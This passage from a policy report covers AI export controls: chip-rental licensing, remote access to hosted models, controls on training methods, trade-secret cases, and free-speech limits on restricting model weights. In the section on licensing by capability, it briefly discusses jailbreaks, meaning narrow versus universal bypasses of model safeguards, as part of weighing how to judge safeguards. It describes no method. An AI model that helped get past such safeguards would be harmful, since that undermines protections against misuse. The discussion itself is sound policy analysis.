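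Kessler's testimony suggests that the threat may be useful to officials even if they never send another letter. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't take part.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

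BIS applied similar reasoning to hardware in November. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them in another country, and rented computing power is just as useful for training a model. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows, or has reason to know, that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

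BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

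That is a small cluster by frontier standards. At 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit training, 760 of the chips would perform about 3 x 10^17 operations a second. They would need about two years to reach 2 x 10^25 operations, the estimated size of the largest Chinese training runs, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. BIS evidently wanted to know about rentals far smaller than a frontier training run would need, which could still be large enough to fine-tune a model or serve it to many customers.

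Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together if they work as a single pool. Under the rule, chips can also count as serving a company that did not sign the rental contract. For example, if a Singaporean firm rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, or to provide that company with a model, the chips count as serving the Chinese company. A hosted model can therefore come under this rule because of the chips it runs on, even though BIS did not class use of the model as an export.

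How to count several small tenants is less clear. Legal 500 says the threshold applies to the power a data centre provides to "companies" from the restricted countries, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. A data centre with ten Chinese tenants renting 100 H100s each would need a licence if the tenants are counted together, but not if they are counted separately.

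Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the arrangement is reported to BIS.

The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter. Exported chips are physical items, so BIS can attach conditions to their shipment and later use without claiming that computing time is an export. This approach doesn't work for a model that Anthropic serves from Virginia, because the chips there never left the country.

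### Ways to write a rule for remote use

A drafter could exclude remote use, as China's commerce ministry does for online services. The main argument is that the provider keeps control. It can monitor for abuse, fix a weak safeguard quickly and close accounts, none of which is possible once a customer has the weights. Foreign customers also bring in revenue and remain dependent on the provider. Excluding remote use may therefore suit a government that wants to preserve a national lead, as long as the provider can limit distillation, but it does much less to prevent misuse.

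Licensing by customer suits a model that is useful for both attack and defence. The letter of 26 June gave named organisations access to Mythos while everyone else waited, so some defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. It also allowed those organisations' foreign employees to use the model, so security teams didn't have to be split by nationality. But officials can vet dozens of organisations far more easily than millions of customers, and a private list invites favouritism. The list would be easier to trust if the government published its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

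Licensing by capability would apply one standard to every developer, unlike the June letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary 0Y521 entry on its control list once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. A model unusually good at cyber-attacks would then need a licence, while a harmless one could be sold everywhere.

The difficulty is deciding how to treat safeguards. Fable was, in effect, Mythos with safeguards added, and the June dispute was about whether they were good enough. Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak (trick past its safeguards). It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a little information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. A rule that disqualified any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases. A better test would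 be based on how hard a bypass is to find, how much it unlocks, and whether the result goes beyond what people can already get from other models.

Identity checks can support any of these licences. Without them, a provider that has to exclude some users may have to exclude everyone, as Anthropic did on 12 June. The US government already requires such checks for some chips. A January 2026 rule allows certain sales to China only if the recipient conducts "rigorous" screening to prevent unauthorised remote access. Under the November rule, suppliers are supposed to obtain a foreign data centre's records on its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

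These checks are manageable because a data centre has relatively few large tenants, and the checks depend on where a company and its parent have their headquarters. The June letter, by contrast, based its restrictions on each person's citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that developers and their customers may need internal controls to establish users' nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to allow it to collect citizenship data. A business with staff from 30 countries would have to give some employees access to a tool and deny it to others in the same office.

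Citizenship is also a poor guide to which users are dangerous. Checking the account holder's passport doesn't show who is using the account, and it would exclude a Canadian hospital's security team. A provider could reasonably check identity and ownership only for customers who want very high volumes of use or the least restricted cyber abilities. That would cover the customers best placed to distil a model or use it for serious attacks, without collecting passport details from hundreds of millions of users.

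## Restricting the transfer of training methods

Someone who uses a hosted model sees its answers but learns little about how the developer trained it. Knowledge of the training methods can reach a competitor even if the weights never leave the developer's control.

### Why methods are harder to hold than weights

The one-terabyte model in the earlier example takes 42 days to copy out at a cap of one gigabyte an hour. A 100-kilobyte document describing how the developer trained it takes less than half a second, and is the same size as files that employees send all day.

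Part of any training method is unwritten. An engineer who has watched many training runs go wrong may recognise the early signs without being able to say exactly how. Nobody can steal this knowledge in bulk, but a company can't store it securely either, and officials would struggle to describe it in a licence.

Training methods also involve far more people than weights do. RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with weights at its third security level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, though it cites a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The America First Policy Institute quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who complained in 2024 that thousands of people had the most important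 secrets, with almost no background checks, and that people talked at parties.

Competitors often rediscover methods, and it can be hard to tell rediscovery from copying. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, most American companies had not yet publicly matched OpenAI's recent advance in models that reason step by step. DeepSeek could have worked out much of the method itself even if, as the America First Policy Institute argues, it relied on OpenAI's outputs for training.

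### How much of a lead rests on secret methods

The best available estimate comes from a comparison of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 x log10(compute) + period + developer + model

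The "period" term captures progress shared across the field, the "developer" term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the "model" term covers whatever is left. The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a model that scores 50% has odds of 1. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which raises that score to 69%. A secret method that made training ten times as efficient would have the same effect without extra chips.

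Mertens and colleagues did find such advantages. Differences between developers explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models they included. At the frontier, however, compute mattered much more, accounting for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Compute for the top models had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress had made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

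Training methods made a bigger difference below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50, and secret and shared techniques contributed about equally to the drop.

These results weaken the case for controlling methods to preserve a national lead, because a competitor that stole them would still need enough chips to use them at the frontier. They strengthen the case for controls meant to delay the spread of a particular dangerous capability, because methods help most in reducing the cost of catching up. A leak would still let the recipient get more from its chips. If a developer with enough chips for 2 x 10^25 operations learned to train three times as efficiently, it would get results that previously took 6 x 10^25.

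The developer's share could be too low because the equation gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so a secret that a company discovered in 2024 and used in a single model would count as part of the model term. It could also be too high because the developer term includes good datasets and the use of other models as teachers, which a departing engineer might not be able to take along. Mertens and colleagues also calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which probably misses much of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind later reasoning models.

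### What American export law covers

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), most entries on the control list cover technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that put the item on the list. This would include a manufacturing step that lets a chip reach a controlled speed, but not a general guide to keeping the factory clean.

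No entry on the Commerce Control List covers AI training methods. BIS listed closed weights in January 2025 but did not list the know-how for producing them, and it has since abandoned the control on weights. Advanced chips are listed, so exporting the know-how for making them requires a licence for many destinations. A recipe for mixing training data doesn't fit the EAR's definition of technology for "using" those chips, because the EAR define use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing taken together.

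Unpublished methods are still subject to the EAR, in the residual class called EAR99. A developer may need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, and the Entity List, end-use restrictions and is-informed letters apply to them as they do to weights. A developer normally needs no licence to send them to an ordinary foreign company, including most companies in China.

Export law can also apply to help given without a document. For example, explaining a controlled process by telephone counts as releasing technology. Other rules forbid Americans to support certain activities without a licence, even if no American item is involved. These rules cover weapons of mass destruction, foreign military intelligence and some advanced chipmaking in China, but not ordinary AI training.

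Under the deemed export rule, a company needs a licence to show technology or source code to a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same material to that person's country. AI developers can therefore usually share training methods among their staff at present. If BIS listed those methods, developers would have to divide research teams partly by nationality.

Requiring licences under the deemed export rule could affect a large part of the workforce. The America First Policy Institute cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China, and infers that they are likely to be Chinese nationals. The 38% figure overstates how many would need a licence, because some have since become American citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't cover.

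Members of Congress have proposed broader powers. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill that lapsed, would have let the Commerce Department bar Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems that threaten national security. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would prohibit Americans from giving any help to advance AI in China. Scher and colleagues point to older laws that a government could adapt, including the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies forbid inventors to disclose or use an invention.

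BIS could also write a new entry for the technology required to develop models above a threshold, but a threshold based on training compute would be a poor choice. Code that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together might be peculiarly responsible for reaching 10^26 operations, but a clever data recipe would not be, and it might even let a developer stay below the threshold. A threshold based on capability would make it easier to cover the methods that matter.

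### Five transfers under the rules

The table assumes that the owner of the method has agreed to the transfer, except where an engineer takes know-how to a new job. The Chinese column covers methods used to train a model above the thresholds in the October 2026 draft.

| Transfer | American export law now | If BIS listed frontier training methods | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training recipe emailed abroad | Export, normally without a licence | Licence, depending on the destination | Export that needs a licence |
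| Internal training code shown to a foreign colleague at home | Deemed export, normally without a licence | Licence, depending on nationality | Probably not an export until the code leaves the country |
| Reinforcement-learning environment sold to a foreign developer | Export of software, normally without a licence | Licence only if the entry also covers software | Uncertain |
| Engineer changes employer | The move itself is not an export | Licence before revealing listed methods to foreigners | Uncertain |
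| Consultant advises a foreign developer | Normally no licence | Licence if the advice reveals listed methods | Probably an export if technical know-how leaves the country |

A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of practice tasks packaged with the tools a model needs and a program that scores its attempts. Building a good one takes a lot of judgement about what the model should practise and how to prevent cheating. The buyer benefits from that judgement by running the environment, without learning how to build one. A rule that covered only "technology" would therefore not cover the environment. The seller may also be a small specialist company that has never trained a frontier model, so duties on frontier developers wouldn't apply to it.

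Whether export law applies to an engineer who changes jobs depends on what the engineer reveals and to whom. Moving from one Californian developer to another is not an export, but teaching a listed method to the new employer's foreign staff would be. Officials would have little chance of detecting this if the engineer took no files, and the former employer's lawyers would probably notice it first.

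Advice from consultants is even harder to regulate. Suppose a consultant reviews a client's failed training run and recommends lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. This is standard textbook advice. But the consultant may have chosen it over other standard remedies because secret experiments at a previous employer showed that it works at very large scale. The recommendation would then pass on the result of those experiments without mentioning them. A licensing officer couldn't tell from the words alone whether the advice came from a textbook or from the experiments.

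### Compartments, contracts and lawsuits

Developers can restrict transfers without waiting for export law by dividing work into compartments so that, for instance, the people who choose the training data never see the code for the network. This limits what one person can take, but it also stops teams from learning from each other, and good ideas often come from combining several people's work. The America First Policy Institute says American developers have little incentive to pay for strong security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country rather than on them. A 2026 defence law requires standards for AI security, but they will apply only to military contractors and have no deadline.

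Confidentiality terms in employment contracts still bind people after they leave. Companies can also use these terms to hide failures. According to the America First Policy Institute, AI companies reportedly have, or have had, agreements that stop researchers from criticising the companies' security. A government that relies on these contracts should make sure they let staff report problems to officials.

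A ban on working for a competitor could keep know-how from rivals until it was out of date. But California, where several leading American developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all such bans, while Britain allows reasonable ones. These bans are also hard on employees and slow the spread of ideas between companies, including ideas about safety.

Companies can also use trade-secret suits to restrict the transfer of training methods. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing use of these suits to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other intellectual property protection for AI.

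In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets about the Grok model. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. A month later, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain source code and other secrets.

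Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June. In February she said that xAI had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time. The amended complaint described interviewers asking about past projects, which she considered routine in hiring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that employers might otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

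Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware rather than training methods, but its allegations are more specific. The Daily Record's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) says Apple accuses one engineer of keeping a work laptop and later downloading dozens of confidential files, and OpenAI's hardware chief of encouraging job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. If proven, Apple's claims would provide the evidence of the new employer's own conduct that Lin found missing in xAI's case.

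Lawsuits like these can discourage people from taking files and put some pressure on companies to train their recruiters, but they do much less to stop people from using what they remember. The case against OpenAI also lasted about nine months without reaching trial, long enough for a disputed training method to become outdated.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case over AI know-how was mainly about the hardware and software used to train models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors presented evidence that the files ran to more than 2,000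 pages. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding had an intern scan his identity card at Google so that he would appear to be at work while he promoted Zhisuan in China.

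Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Law, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

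In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme only later in 2023. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison for the thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen" effort. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

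The America First Policy Institute's brief, published before the August ruling, says that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. The ruling does not support that claim. It remains proven that Ding stole valuable secrets and hoped to profit from them in China, which is serious enough for a company trying to protect its methods.

The government later used sanctions to punish companies that the criminal case could not reach. On 19 October, almost three years after Ding left Google, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits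 Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

A deemed export rule for AI methods would probably not have kept the files from Ding. He became a permanent resident in 2021, so Google could have shown him controlled technology without a licence. Better monitoring of uploads would have been more useful.

### China's controls on know-how and researchers

China's October 2026 draft explicitly covers methods. According to ChinaTalk, the items that would need a licence for models above the thresholds include source code, architecture design, and techniques for improving training and speeding up the finished model. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights but keep their training code and data preparation private, so the entries on know-how could matter more to them than the one on weights.

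Whether the draft controls a method depends on the model it belongs to. A new training technique could therefore leave China freely if the developer had tried it only on small models, even if it would work just as well on a large one. A foreign competitor might value that technique more than the code of an inefficient model with two trillion parameters.

The registration form that accompanies the draft asks for details of exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. If so, a Chinese developer with engineers in Singapore might have to register before giving them access to its internal code.

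Licences can't erase training methods from researchers' memories, but travel limits can keep those researchers in the country. The America First Policy Institute cites a 2025 press report that DeepSeek researchers had to hand in their passports, and treats this as an example of state control. The institute's brief does not identify a published rule requiring this, so it is unclear how many people such limits affect or how someone could challenge them. Travel limits also don't stop researchers from sharing methods by video call, and they give ambitious researchers a reason to leave before they learn anything important.

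Buying a company is another way to acquire know-how, since the buyer gets the code and the people who wrote it. This gave China one reason to care about Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). According to ChinaTalk, the commerce ministry reviewed the deal first, and China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then led the security review that reversed it. Reversing a sale can return a company to its former owners, but it can't remove what the buyer's engineers learned in the meantime, so requiring a licence before the sale would protect know-how better.

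### The proposal to restrict research itself

The controls described so far would stop people from passing on a method, but Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want to stop people from developing some methods at all. Their proposed international agreement would prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

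Better training methods would gradually make those limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that takes 10^24 operations today would then take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and anyone could train a model with it without approval. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Stricter thresholds could compensate for a while, but officials would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

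Mertens and colleagues found that methods had their largest effect in making older capabilities cheaper, which gives this argument some support. But their data doesn't show that a model trained with 10^22 operations could ever become dangerous. Efficiency gains might slow before then, particularly if nobody were allowed to test new ideas on large models.

Article VIII of the proposal would restrict improvements to general-purpose training that significantly raise capability or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It would also restrict methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as either "banned" or "controlled", meaning that governments monitor it. States could not fund, teach, publish or supervise banned research. These rules would cover the consultant and the engineer in the earlier cases,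 whom export law barely affects.

Scher and colleagues would allow research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. A different version, *Article VIII*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such exemption. It would restrict any improvement to frontier methods that increased capability or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

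Scher and colleagues propose that governments check compliance by interviewing researchers, following where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They also propose incentives, citing a centre established in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But they accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, and that a ban is harder when the knowledge is already spread across private companies.

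The restrictions would harm science considerably. A biologist who uses a general-purpose model benefits when that model improves, so an exemption for biology software would preserve only part of that benefit. The restriction on chip design would also block chips that use less electricity, which would keep costs higher for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the restrictions they propose might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

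Safety research is a harder problem for the proposal, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to give that research time to succeed. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable, so someone would have to decide whether to allow such work. The "controlled" category might let it continue under supervision. But researchers would have to make their work available to an international body led by the United States and China, and some might avoid any project that the body could later ban.

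Whether the halt is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe and how soon someone could build it. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the halt. The proposal would undermine the goal of a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead.

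## Open publication and free speech as limits on control

A ban on publishing AI research, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would face two legal obstacles in the United States. Export law exempts published information, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far the government could change that exemption. Both obstacles also apply to attempts to stop a company from posting its model's weights, although the First Amendment probably protects weights less than research papers.

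### What export law leaves out

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the online edition of American federal regulations, excludes technology and software from the EAR once the public can get them "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting them in a public library, presenting them at an open conference or posting them on a public website is enough. Authors can also send a manuscript or an algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, as long as they intend to make it public if a journal accepts it.

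A separate exclusion covers work in progress. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), results from fundamental research that researchers intend to publish are outside the EAR. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily share and haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A university laboratory can therefore discuss its unpublished results with foreign students. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology lent to the laboratory for the work, so a company's secret training code would remain subject to the EAR.

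A paper on a training method is outside the EAR from the time its authors submit it. Code in a public repository also counts as published, but code in a private one doesn't, even if thousands of employees can read it. Weights count as published if anyone may download them and pass them on. According to the National Law Review, for example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution. Meta's first LLaMA model would not have qualified while only approved researchers could get it. The status of weights that anyone may download but not share is less clear, and a cautious company would ask BIS about them.

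Because of these exclusions, the American weights control of 2025 would have required a developer to get a licence to sell a closed model's weights to a bank in Nairobi, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

BIS could close this gap by making an exception, as it has done twice before. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets separate conditions. Files posted online also stay under the EAR if a 3D printer or similar machine can use them directly to make a gun. The gun exception is the closer precedent for weights because it covers files that a machine can use directly but not writing about how guns work.

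### Current American policy on open weights

As of November 2026, the United States requires no export licence to publish a model's weights, however capable the model. The 2025 control on model weights exempted open models. BIS formally deleted that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight, so closed weights no longer face a general licence requirement either. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. Government testing before release is voluntary.

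Export controls can still restrict what Americans do with a model after it is published. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the EAR can apply to activities as well as items. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit adapt a published model could therefore need a licence, even though anyone could freely download it.

### What courts have decided about code and secrets

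If the government restricted publication, a court would have to decide whether the First Amendment covers what was restricted and, if so, how strong a justification the government needs. If a rule targets what people say, the government must show that it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest ("strict scrutiny"). A rule that applies regardless of the message needs only a substantial connection to an important interest ("intermediate scrutiny"). Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

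The main court cases on code come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department required a licence for the source code, the text a programmer writes. The department clarified in 1995 that this requirement didn't cover his academic paper, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

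In 1999, a divided panel of that court ruled for Bernstein. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes Judge Betty Fletcher comparing cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations. She also objected that officials could delay publication indefinitely with "no clear criteria for review".

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) is not binding, though other courts still cite it. The court withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work.

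*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states. A professor wanted to post encryption code on his website, and the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court also treated code as speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

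The closest case on dangerous knowledge is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article that was supposed to contain the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The judge granted the order, reasoning that information destructive enough could end free speech along with everything else. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar material, and no appeals court ever ruled on the order.

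The judge in *Progressive* had to consider a demanding test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To justify a prior restraint, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher thought in September 2025 that the government would struggle to justify restrictions on AI research under this test, because it could prove what a hydrogen bomb does but had no comparable proof for AI.

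### Whether weights are speech or a working tool

No court in these cases considered model weights. Rozenshtein argues that weights are instructions to a machine. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and see what it does, but even an expert can't do that with billions of numbers. People can learn from studying a model, but they can also learn from taking apart a padlock, and that doesn't make selling padlocks speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights*, where they call releasing weights conduct rather than speech.

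Mark and Scher separate weights from the algorithms used in training. People write, discuss and teach the algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Mark and Scher compare weights to compiled object code, but they overstate *Bernstein* when they say the court declined to protect such code. The court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it, as the Third Circuit pointed out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The *Corley* court went further and presumed that programmers could use object code to communicate with each other.

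Researchers exchange weights to check one another's results and to study how models work inside. This exchange is at least partly communication, which supports the argument that weights are speech. A company that posts a model mainly so that customers can run it has a much weaker claim that its weights are speech.

Such a company could make a better argument from the rights of the people who use the model. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) and *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (TechFreedom, 2026) both argue that many chatbot answers are protected speech. A Lawfare article goes further and says that laws on large language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. If people have a right to use a model, a ban on its weights might violate that right, just as a ban on selling a video game would.

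Rozenshtein accepts the comparison with video games but replies that most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because everyone lost access to Anthropic's two hosted models after the June 2026 directive. People could have kept using those models if they had downloaded the weights. But protecting some uses of a model doesn't make every copy of its weights speech, and the first court to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech did not decide the question in 2025.

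The best guide so far is the Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling on Defense Distributed, a Texas company that wanted to send files for 3D-printed guns to people in New Jersey. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the particular use that a law restricts communicates ideas. To decide this, judges should look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys. The company lost because it hadn't explained what its files were or how people used them.

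Under that approach, the answer could depend on the circumstances. A student who posts a small model so that others can test a claim in her paper is probably communicating an idea. A company that posts a trillion-parameter model as a product is mostly supplying a tool, and the government should be able to regulate it without strict scrutiny. On 10 August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hold that communicative code needs no further proof of expressiveness (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). If the Court took the case and agreed, it would be easier to argue that weights are speech.

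Even then, courts might uphold a limit on releasing weights. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proving that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons, but might not extend to the more speculative danger of humans losing control of AI.

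Mark and Scher say that a licensing scheme for speech also needs procedural safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government carry the burden of justifying a refusal. They think a general scheme would require a new law from Congress. Officials could hardly run release licences the way they ran the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, with an unpublished letter and no stated criteria for restoring access.

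### Encryption and nuclear secrets compared

The government has tried before to control knowledge it considered dangerous, with very different results. It largely gave up its controls on encryption in the 1990s and 2000s, partly because programmers abroad could write equally good software and businesses needed encryption to trade online. But nuclear secrecy has lasted 80 years. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on nuclear weapons is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who never had access to government files.

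| Feature | Encryption software | Nuclear weapon designs | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert read it? | Yes, as source code | Yes | No | Yes, when written down |
| What does it take to use? | An ordinary computer | Fissile material and specialised factories | A laptop for small models, a cluster of chips for the largest | Thousands of advanced chips at the frontier |
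| Who can produce it? | Individuals and companies | Mostly governments | A few companies at the frontier | Companies and universities |
| How wide is its civilian use? | Very wide | Almost none | Very wide | Wide |

Model weights spread like encryption software. Copies cost almost nothing, work immediately and are useful to millions of people who mean no harm. But anyone with enough skill could write an encryption program, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so regulators have far fewer producers to watch. Enriched uranium also has few producers, but it can't be copied as weights can.

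Training methods look more like nuclear science, because using them fully requires scarce equipment. Withholding them can also work for a time. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers in 1940. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

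But the physicists were a small group who agreed on the danger and had a common enemy. Thousands of people in competing companies and universities know how to train models, and much of what they know is already in textbooks. If every new efficiency technique were secret by law as soon as someone devised it, a graduate student could commit a crime by doing homework.

Such a law would also be hard to enforce. Prosecutors avoid trials over nuclear secrets because they may have to reveal more of the secret to prove the crime. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing Israel about 150 documents, some containing nuclear weapons data. Prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of under the Atomic Energy Act. The long record of nuclear secrecy therefore only modestly supports secrecy in AI, especially since the difficulty of getting fissile material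 may have done more than secrecy to stop the bomb from spreading.

### The case for and against publishing weights

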